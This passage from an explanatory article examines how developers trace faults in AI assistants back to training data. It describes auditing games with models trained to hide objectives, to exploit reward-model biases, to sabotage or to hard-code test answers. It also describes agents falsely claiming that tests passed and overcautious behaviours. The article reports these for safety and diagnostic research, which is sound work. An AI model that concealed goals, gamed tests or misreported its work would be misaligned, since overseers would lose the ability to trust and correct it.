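Separating pre-training from later training is harder. In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson tried to do it from output alone. He asked GPT-4 for parts of web pages, such as forms and menus, ten times each and checked the code by hand. It often lacked proper labels or grouping. The code improved dramatically when he added sample corrections to the prompt, and he concluded that the training data probably contained too few good examples. But GPT-4 must have learned a good deal about accessible code to respond so well to a few corrections. The result fits equally well with later training that never rewarded the model for using what it had learned.

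Companies that release open-weight models sometimes publish both the base model and the fine-tuned assistant. If the base model already has the habit, pre-training is enough to produce it. A base model isn't trained to follow rules, so the tester would have to give it an unfinished web page, perhaps with a comment that the page meets WCAG 2.2 AA, and let it write the rest.

Comparing base and fine-tuned models can be misleading, as two studies of other kinds of bias show. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers in response to misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user. Fine-tuned models did this much more often than base models, which almost never did. That difference alone does not establish that fine-tuning caused the bias.

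Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested that kind of conclusion by swapping fine-tuning data between models. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets of instructions and responses, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias.

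One of these biases is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After each was fine-tuned on its usual dataset, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones, so the base model had largely determined the direction of the bias. A developer who saw only the first four scores would blame the fine-tuning data instead, because the bias was barely visible before fine-tuning.

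Across all 32 biases, too, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. However, these are small, older models that also differ in architecture, so "pre-training" here includes every difference between the two base models. The researchers also used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few weights, which might preserve more of the base model's behaviour, but they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

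Even a published base model may show the effects of fine-tuning. In the study of misleading cues, the base version of Qwen followed the cues unusually often. This may be because its developer had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. A habit learned in one model's fine-tuning could then pass to the next model through its pre-training data.

Outsiders can't make these comparisons for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its base models. An experiment on open-weight models could show that pre-training can produce the habit EstiShay described, but not that it did so in Claude.

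### The model's explanation of itself

According to Gustafson, the phrase "values problem" came from Claude, so the main evidence about the cause is the model's own account. A model can reread the text in its context, so it may correctly report that it received a rule or that another instruction conflicted with it. But like the agent in the Cursor thread, it has no such record of its training. What it says about its training is more likely to reflect common explanations in the texts it learned from, and many people have written that software developers neglect accessibility.

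The question can also suggest the answer. A user who asks "Why do you treat accessibility as optional?" has already assumed that the model does, and a model inclined to agree with users will accept that assumption and offer a cause.

Testers can check whether such explanations help with diagnosis by creating the same symptom in several known ways. They could delete the accessibility rule before it reached the model in one group of sessions, and in another keep the rule but add an instruction to make the smallest possible change. Whenever the agent left out the accessibility work, they would ask it why. If the model cited its priorities about equally often in both groups, that answer would be useless for diagnosis. If it said in the first group that it had never received the rule, its account of its context would be useful, but its account of its training would be no more reliable. Testing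 its account of its training requires a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that testers can compare its explanation with the actual cause.

Like an explanation given afterwards, the reasoning a model writes while it works can be a poor guide to what the model does. Huq and colleagues could read summaries of this reasoning for 81 of their 90 original runs, and accessibility came up in 39 of those summaries. The sites from those 39 runs had an average accessibility score of 89.7. The average for all 81 was 88.6, which implies about 87.6 for the other 42. The number of mentions was only weakly correlated with the score (0.21, p = 0.057). With the general skill, accessibility came up in the reasoning in all 22 runs where it was readable, yet only 11 of the 24 runs included an accessibility check.

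Saebo and colleagues compared behaviour with stated intentions more directly. A script checked whether the agent had broken the rule, and another language model read the session for signs that the agent had done so deliberately. For GPT-5 mini's drift from speed towards security, the two measures agreed closely, with both rates rising from 0% to 100% by the ninth request, so the agent was openly planning to break the rule.

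The script and the language model gave different results for the rule to write passwords into the code. When the code contained no arguments against the rule, the script found more and more violations, but the language model found no matching plans to break it. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents were simply failing to follow the instruction. That is reasonable, but every such violation also made the code more secure, so the agents may have had a preference they never stated. The lack of a stated reason is consistent with both explanations.

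The experiment's best evidence about causes came from measuring how the models' behaviour changed when researchers added comments to the code, not from what the models said. For example, GPT-5 mini never broke a rule requiring it to keep personal data in identifiable form until the researchers added comments urging it to protect privacy. It then broke the rule nearly every time, which shows that the comments caused the violations.

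Models can also misread records of their own work, as bcherny suggested Claude might have done in the analysis behind Laurenzo's issue.

### How far should one report change a developer's mind?

A calculation with invented likelihoods shows how much a report like EstiShay's can establish. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model itself is at fault, rather than the harness, the servers or the user's setup. Zhang and colleagues attributed the same share of closed bugs to the AI's own logic and behaviour, though 10% is probably too low for complaints of this kind. Suppose also that the reported symptom is 60% likely if the model is at fault and 10% likely if it isn't.

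Out of 1,000 such cases, the model would be at fault in 100, and 60 of these would show the symptom. Of the other 900, 90 would show it. The probability that the model is at fault, given the symptom, is therefore

60 / (60 + 90) = 40%

The report has quadrupled the probability that the model is the cause, but something else is still more likely. The result also depends heavily on the initial probability. If that had been 30%, the same report would have raised it to 72%.

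Knowing that the model is at fault doesn't identify the dataset or reward signal responsible. Suppose that in 100 such cases, pre-training is responsible for 50, rewards for 30 and fine-tuning examples for 20. If each cause produces the symptom 60% of the time, the symptom will appear in 30, 18 and 12 of those cases respectively. These proportions are the same as before, so seeing the symptom doesn't help identify the cause.

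| | Before the report | After the report | After the security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Rewards | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning examples | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| **Model at fault, in total** | **10%** | **40%** | **70%** |

The last column assumes that the agent then follows an equally demanding security rule, and that this result is 70% likely if the model is at fault, whichever part of training is responsible, and 20% likely if it isn't. The developer would now have good reason to suspect the model. But the three training causes are still in the ratio of 5 to 3 to 2, because each piece of evidence is equally likely under all three. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio. Claude's own explanation wouldn't change any of the numbers if Claude would have given the same one whatever the cause.

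If two users report the same symptom and both use Claude Code, the second report does little to rule out a fault in the harness, because that fault would affect them both. Treating the reports as independent would raise the probability too far, from 40% to 80%. A report from someone who used Claude in different software would be much more informative.

### When behaviour does narrow the field

This scepticism can go too far, because some patterns of behaviour are so specific that few causes could produce them. For example, ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often under one personality as elsewhere, which a faulty server could hardly have caused. An investigator with those figures would have known to look at what was distinctive about that personality, even without access to the reward signals.

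Developers can also separate the model's effect from that of the software around it by checking whether a pattern persists across products. Huq and colleagues ran each of their four models in all three harnesses. Average accessibility scores for the harnesses were within about a point of one another, while the models' averages ranged from 84.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. This is fairly good evidence that a site's default accessibility depends on the model's weights. It also gives some reason to doubt that Claude is unusually biased against accessible code, since the Claude model scored highest. But the researchers gave the agents no accessibility rule, so the result doesn't show how well Claude follows one.

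Behaviour can also be evidence that training did not cause a fault. In the same experiment, 29 of the 30 course catalogue sites did not declare the language of part of the site, which a screen reader needs to know to pronounce the text correctly. None of the 60 other sites had this fault. The same models built all three kinds of site, so a general tendency to omit the declaration should have appeared in the other two kinds as well. The cause was more likely something particular to the catalogue, perhaps the documents that the sites displayed inside their pages.

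Itzhak and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that behaviour can reveal something about training. When they automatically grouped their fine-tuned models using only the models' answers in thousands of test scenarios, the groups matched the two base models with only two exceptions. But the groups overlapped a good deal, and the researchers could interpret them only because they knew how each model had been trained. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable set of Claude models.

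For issue #56079, the evidence would be convincing if several versions of Claude broke a narrow accessibility rule in Claude Code, in another company's harness and through the API, but followed an equally demanding security rule. If other companies' models followed both rules under the same conditions, the task itself would be an unlikely explanation. Anthropic would then have good reason to look for a cause in something those versions of Claude share. It could start by using its reward signals to score pairs of web pages that differ only in accessibility, and checking whether the accessible page ever scores higher.

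## How much does access to training data and model internals improve a diagnosis?

Developers can do things that the users who file reports can't, such as search the training data, compare saved versions of a model and inspect its internal computations. This access should make diagnosis more reliable, but real cases seldom show whether it does, because there is no known correct answer to check the developer's diagnosis against. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, for example, is convincing partly because it is internally consistent, which a wrong explanation could also be.

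Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model, known as a model organism, and asking someone to investigate it without telling them what is wrong. Since the researchers know what the fault is, they can mark the diagnosis right or wrong.

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, even by exploiting their errors. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the training worked and reports repeating it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

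The original researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as scoring answers higher for needless decimal points ("31.0 days"). They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases and hide its objective. According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour, and this invented bias helped with the hiding.

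Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could inspect its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This suggests that access helps, but only one team lacked it, and teams also differ in skill. No team could repeat the exercise, because by then it would know the answer.

The replication shows more clearly why questioning the model might not be enough. Its later stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers left five of the biases out of these pairs, yet DPO made the model exploit those five more often too. The model must have learned about them from the documents, and the preference training then made it act on that knowledge. Either stage could therefore be called the training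 cause of those habits.

In one published conversation, a user asked the model why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the last stage of training, the model attributed this to a bias in the reward models, which was essentially correct. After the last stage, which trained it not to reveal its objective, it still had the habit but said only that it found this way of expressing probabilities helpful. The earlier explanation was useful, but the researchers had given that version an unusual advantage by training it on descriptions of its own faults.

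More unusual ways of questioning the model also failed. The researchers had it write the user's next message, or continue a text about an assistant whose odd behaviour had an unstated cause. These methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, in the original experiment, but in almost none after the last stage of the replication.

The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to particular kinds of content. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model cited a country's population, added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also responded to the invented documents, so it connected habits that seem unrelated in conversation. But in the original Llama model the same feature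 responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might not have known how to interpret it. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature, and say they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't.

### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the game repeatedly, because it starts each run without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

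If each agent succeeds 13% of the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but a person or another system would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones. Anthropic says interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so they may do worse on a new one.

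Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. One writes evaluations for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person has to read the many conversations it flags.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, by training some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They combined each method with two ways of training models not to confess the behaviour, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.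 It got ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model at all. It used another model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target model then continued. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity helped much less, and only on some models:

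| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average effect of tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

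More information can make an investigator worse if much of it is misleading. One tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have. The agent investigated these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had a good clue but failed to use it. Some models cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

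AuditBench doesn't test the value of training data, because none of its 13 sets of tools could search it. The agent also only had to name the behaviour, which a user's bug report would already describe, and not its cause. And since every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent cleared both and identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. This is encouraging, but there were only five models, and the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide.

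### A root cause that grew too large

Anthropic has published the record of one agent's 780-turn investigation of the model with the hidden objective. The agent had tools to question the model and search its training data. In its notes, the agent described its goal as finding the root cause of the misalignment and every behaviour that came from it.

By turn 30, the agent suspected that reward-model training had given the model a commercial bias, apparently because the model kept recommending things like bottled water. Around turn 126, it searched the training data, found an invented study about biases in reward models, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024", and changed its explanation. The search improved the diagnosis because the model had learned about the biases from the invented documents, which the agent had not found through conversation.

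At this point, the agent's diagnosis was incomplete but mostly right. But it kept finding odd behaviour in new subjects, such as chemical facts in answers about beekeeping. It decided that research on reward models could never have covered beekeeping, so the training data must contain fabricated material on that too. In its final report, the agent blamed "extensive coordinated fabricated content" across nearly all areas of knowledge, with 95% confidence, and listed 139 behaviours that supposedly result from it.

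A simpler explanation for the beekeeping is that a model that has learned to mention chemical elements will do so in many subjects, including ones that never came up in its training. The replication found the same kind of generalisation with the biases it held back. Other entries in the list, such as inventing scientists, are faults that ordinary language models also have. Some entries aren't behaviours at all. Number 138, for example, is a claim that the behaviours' "complete learnability" proves where they came from.

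The agent also argued that the behaviours must come from training content because a system prompt could suppress them. But system prompts can suppress habits whatever their source. OpenAI, for example, used an instruction about goblins to try to suppress a habit that it attributed to a reward. The agent's final explanation also omits the training that made the model act on the documents, although its first hypothesis had at least mentioned reward models.

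The agent could have shortened the list by putting the same questions to a similar model without the planted fault and crossing out everything that both models did, but its tools don't seem to have included such a control. The instruction to find every resulting behaviour may also have encouraged it to attribute each new oddity to the cause it had already found. A developer with a convincing root cause and many unexplained bug reports could easily do the same.

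### Searching the training data

The simplest way to trace a behaviour to data is a literal text search, which returns every document containing a given string. This works well when the behaviour involves a distinctive word, such as "goblin". BM25, a standard method in search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Semantic search converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which lets it match texts that share no words. In the investigation just described, semantic search found documents about more than 25 further behaviours at turn 606, long after the agent had found the first invented study.

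These methods find data that resemble the behaviour, but they don't show that the data had any effect. If a reward signal had caused an agent's habit of running linters, for example, a search would still find plenty of programmers fixing linter errors. Search also works badly when the problem is missing data, because there is no document to find. For instance, a model might leave out accessibility features because its training data contained too few good examples.

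### Influence functions

Developers use influence functions to estimate how a model's output would change if they removed one training example and trained the model again. Measuring this exactly would take a separate training run for every example, so the method calculates an approximate answer from the finished model.

Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss lists how much it would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. For a training example *z* and a query *q*, which is the output to be explained, the influence is

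*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

The score is the gradient of the query, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the training example. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. A positive score means removing the example would make the output less likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The loss has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first weight's contribution by 0.25 and the second's by 2. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

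| Training example | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

B matters twice as much as A, although comparing the gradients alone makes A look four times as important as B. The curvature is steep for the first weight, so the rest of the training data would keep it almost unchanged if A were removed. The second weight is freer to move. With 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise the loss on the query by about 2 / 1,000, or 0.002.

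### What has to be approximated

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store or invert. A common shortcut called K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) breaks K-FAC down into three approximations, each of which can introduce error. Other methods leave out the Hessian and compare only the gradients, which would have put A and B in the wrong order in the example above.

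Researchers usually also compress the gradients, and many use only the gradients' direction to score examples, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate. By this point, the calculation may differ considerably from the formula.

The formula also depends on assumptions that don't hold for language models. It requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It also needs the inverse of the Hessian, which may not exist. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using a statistical estimate instead of the Hessian. Removing one example at a time can also miss a group's combined effect. If 50 near-identical examples teach a model to flatter, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though the group caused the flattery.

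In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training data. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or type of grammar, such as reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"). This let them check that a model had learned the property from those sentences before using an influence function to find them. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property, and the results depended on the property, the model size and the version of the method.

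In earlier work, the text-search method BM25 reportedly beat influence functions at finding documents that state a given fact. In another study, such documents appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. These results are weaker evidence against influence functions than they seem, because a document can state a fact without being the reason the model knows it. A text search that finds such a document may still have found the wrong cause. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, therefore tests separately how useful the scores are for a task and whether they agree with actual retraining.

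### Do the scores predict what retraining does?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to misbehaviour that a model learned after pre-training. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Models trained this way often start giving harmful answers on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An automatic judge rated about 45% of this model's answers to a set of test questions as misaligned.

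To define the behaviour they wanted to explain, the researchers had the model answer each test question ten times and compared the harmful answers with the acceptable ones. Without that comparison, the method might have found examples that taught the model to give advice or write English. They then ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model, using 12 random starting points and orderings for each experiment.

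| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

The influence scores contained information, since removing equally large parts of the data, selected by score, had opposite effects. A classifier also rated how harmful each example looked, but removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. In a separate test, the researchers mixed good advice with bad. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly and the influence scores did not, yet filtering by influence reduced the misalignment at least as well as filtering by the classifier. So the examples that most resemble the fault aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to it.

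Removing the 1,180 most influential examples left most of the misalignment in place because the other 4,720 were still bad advice. Training on just 5% of the examples, even chosen at random, produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. A developer who removed only the top-ranked examples and saw a 5-point improvement might therefore conclude that the dataset wasn't the main cause, when it was the whole cause. The influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer can't fully rely on rankings from a cheaper model.

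### Comparing versions before and after a training stage

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a behaviour is absent from the checkpoint before a training stage and present in the one after it, that stage brought it out. Comparing checkpoints is often the quickest way to narrow down a training cause, and it requires no theory about which examples or rewards were responsible.

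Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this with OLMo 2 7B, an older model from the same family, and found a fault that nobody had planted. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost always refused harmful requests. After the next stage, DPO, it still refused plain harmful requests, but when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", it gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time across 12,000 answers to 120 prompts. A safety test that used only plain harmful requests would have missed this.

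The researchers found this fault without looking for it. They compared the two checkpoints' answers to ordinary user prompts and grouped the differences by the training pairs they resembled. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as titles now appearing in bold. Another contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one obeyed.

To trace the fault to particular data, they used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They fed a harmful answer and a refusal to the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for each of the 378,341 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They treated a pair as a possible cause of the fault if its direction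 closely matched the first one.

The most suspect examples were harmful requests for which the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. OLMo's developers had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, and in these cases it had evidently graded the compliant answer higher.

Researchers can also compare internal features across checkpoints. A forum post, *When are concealment features learned*, examines the three published checkpoints of the auditing-game replication, starting from 43 features that are more active when the model hides its objective. One of the features it follows is absent from the original Llama, so it must have appeared during the added training. But a feature that appears along with a behaviour may be a side effect. To show that it contributes to the behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour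 changes. When Xiao and Aranguri added their direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 29% on the trigger prompts but changed little on the same requests without the extra instruction.

### Retraining without the suspects

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint with changed data. In some runs they removed 30,000 suspect pairs, about 8% of the total. In others they kept the pairs but switched the labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. They also tried other ways of choosing the pairs. With the original data, the rate of harmful answers was 7.63%.

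| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Labels switched |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By similarity of gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By an AI judge's rating of toxicity | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By similarity of activations | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The random runs make this persuasive. Removing any 30,000 pairs might have weakened the fault just by reducing the amount of training, but random removal made little difference. Removing the suspect pairs cut the rate by more than half compared with that control. Switching labels at random had a larger effect than random removal, so part of the improvement in the right-hand column probably doesn't come from choosing the right pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about 4 points, while removal caused no such drop.

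The ranking of the methods is less certain. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the AI judge did best, at 3.48%, and activation similarity did worst of the methods other than random choice, at 5.13%. Random removals of different sizes gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%. Differences of about a point between methods may therefore be luck, especially since the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts, not the randomness of training.

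The retraining is strong evidence that the mislabelled pairs caused most of the fault. The remaining 2.86% could be due to mislabelled pairs that the ranking missed or to a different cause. The root cause may be the instructions given to the grader, GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't have it grade the answers again with better instructions. They did remove all the data from the four source models, out of 20, that had contributed a disproportionate number of suspect pairs, and in the best case the rate fell to 1.17%.

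Each of these methods answers a different question, and only retraining answers the one in the definition of a root cause.

| Method | What it requires | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Saved versions of the model | At which stage did the behaviour appear? |
| Comparing features | Saved versions and their internals | What changed inside the model at the same time? |
| Text or semantic search | Training data | Which data resemble the behaviour? |
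| Influence functions, similarity of activations | Training data and weights | Which data probably contributed to it? |
| Retraining without the suspect | All of these, plus the training code and enough computing power | Would the behaviour have appeared anyway? |

Retraining can test whether a reward caused a behaviour, as well as whether data did. Meta tested the effect of rewarding heart reactions by comparing three models that differed only in the weight on that reward. Developers can use less compute by repeating only the training stage in which the behaviour appeared, as Xiao and Aranguri did. Even a large developer can't retrain a model for every hypothesis, so methods that need less compute are useful mainly for deciding what to remove before retraining.

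### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from faults that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. Researchers typically plant a fault by briefly training a model on a narrow set of examples. According to Minder and colleagues, whose work both AuditBench and Xiao and Aranguri cite, this leaves strong, readable traces in the model's internal activity. A natural fault may develop gradually from thousands of unrelated examples and several rewards. The auditor in a game also knows that there is a fault to find, while a developer reading complaints may be looking for one that doesn't exist.

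One reply to the objection is to plant faults in many different ways and see whether the results hold. AuditBench did this, and the results mostly didn't hold. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that used internals helped on the easiest kind but did slightly more harm than good on the hardest. This supports the objection, since a tool tested only on the easy models would have looked much better than it was. Nobody knows whether a natural fault in a commercial assistant would fall within that range, or where.

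Another reply is to plant the fault more realistically. The forum post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a model organism acquires its fault in roughly the same way as a real model would, its internal representations should be roughly similar too. One way is to let a model learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, with only a small change to its training. The argument is reasonable, but testing it requires comparison with a natural fault.

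Xiao and Aranguri have the best answer so far, because they traced a fault that arose by accident in a large and varied dataset, then confirmed the cause by retraining. However, they studied only one fault in one family of models. They chose OLMo because they needed the data, checkpoints and training code, and they say no other recent, competitive open model comes with all three. The fault may also have been fairly easy to diagnose, since the training examples that caused it, unlike a single mention of a goblin, were plainly wrong once somebody looked at them.

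In one respect, though, the planted faults were harder to diagnose than those in most bug reports. The researchers had trained their models to hide the faults, so the auditor had to discover the behaviour before looking for its cause. ChatGPT's goblins were visible in its replies, and users had already described them. A fairer test would give the auditor a realistic complaint about a planted fault, along with the training data, reward signals and checkpoints, and would score only whether the auditor named the right cause. It should also include some complaints about models with no planted fault.

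## How does a confirmed report become a test and a fix?

Once developers have confirmed a fault, they need a test that measures how often it occurs so they can tell whether a fix has worked. They can write this test before they know the cause. Suppose users report that a coding agent says the code passed tests that the agent never ran, much as Laurenzo complained that Claude claimed to have finished work it hadn't. This fault is fairly easy to test for because the agent's log shows which commands it ran.

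### Building an eval from one report

The developer first has to define the fault precisely. One definition is that the agent says in its final message that the tests passed, but the log contains no successful test run after the agent's last change to the code. This also covers an agent that ran the tests, edited the code again and then reported the old result.

The developer next looks for a minimal reproduction, the smallest setup in which the fault still appears. If the reported session had 60 messages and three rule files, the developer removes one part at a time and reruns the rest. Each version needs several runs, because the fault won't appear every time. If it normally appears in 30% of runs and the removed part made no difference, nine clean runs would happen only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹), so that part probably matters. The final reproduction might be a small project whose test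 command can't start because a package is missing, and a request to fix a bug and make sure the tests pass.

An agent could pass a test built from this case alone by learning to install missing packages. The developer therefore adds cases in other programming languages, and cases where the command times out or the agent lacks permission to run it. The test also needs near misses, which look similar but call for a different response.

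| Case | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| The test command can't start | Say that the tests didn't run |
| The agent runs the tests and they pass | Say that they passed |
| The user pastes in the output of a passing run | Accept the result as the user's |
| The tests pass, then the agent edits the code again | Rerun them, or say that the result is out of date |
| The user wants one word changed on a page, quickly | Make the change without running every test |

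Without near misses, an agent that never mentioned tests would get full marks. The last case resembles a real problem. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to always verify user interface changes, which was too much for a quick change of wording.

A script can find test runs in the log, but a language model usually has to judge whether the final message claims that the tests passed. The developer checks the model's judgements against labels from people. If two people disagree about a message such as "everything should work now", the developer needs to define more clearly what counts as a claim that the tests passed.

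Suppose people label 200 answers and find 40 false claims. The grader catches 36 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 160. That is good enough for this set, where 36 of its 44 flags are right. But if only 0.25% of ordinary sessions contain a false claim, then 100,000 sessions contain 250, of which the grader catches 225. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 99,750, or about 4,990. Only 4% of its flags are right, and the fault seems to affect 5% of sessions instead of 0.25%. Using the script first to exclude sessions with a valid test run would remove many false alarms.

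The developer then runs the eval on older models. If the previous model makes false claims just as often, the latest training didn't introduce the fault. If every model passes every case, the cases are too easy to show anything.

The developer should set the threshold for release before seeing the new model's results, so as not to be tempted to adjust it. A reasonable threshold might require the new model to make fewer false claims than the previous one, and no more mistakes than it made on the near misses. Requiring zero failures wouldn't prove the problem is gone, because a model that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure.

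Similarly, the Claude Code team ranks complaints from users and builds behavioural evals for them one by one, Wu told Willison. For example, users dislike it when Claude tells them to go to sleep, or finishes two of five parts of a task and asks whether to continue. The team runs its full set of evals on each new model. Wu said the set doesn't yet cover everything, and she gave no results.

### How many sessions does a rare fault take?

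OpenAI estimated that the bug that made Codex switch languages affected less than 0.25% of sessions. If a fault occurs in exactly 0.25% of sessions, independently, the chance of missing it in *n* sessions is 0.9975ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9975 ≈ 1,197

A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, which gives 1,200.

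Seeing a fault once is much easier than measuring whether a fix has reduced it. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, showing that a fix has halved the fault's rate from 0.25% to 0.125% takes about 18,800 sessions per version. In the minimal reproduction, where the fault appears in 30% of runs, showing a halving takes only about 120 runs per version. Needing fewer runs is the main practical benefit of a good reproduction, but the result applies only to situations like the one reproduced.

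Developers can also look for the fault where it is most likely to occur. Suppose a script can pick out the 1% of sessions in which the agent mentions tests but the log shows no test run, and these sessions contain 90% of the false claims. The fault's rate among them is 22.5%, so checking 12 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To estimate the overall rate, the developer multiplies 22.5% by 1% and adds the contribution of the other 99% of sessions, estimated from a separate sample. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating.

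### Testing a new model on old conversations

An eval built from reports misses faults that nobody has reported. Models can also often detect that an artificial case is a test, and may then behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses real conversations to try to avoid both problems.

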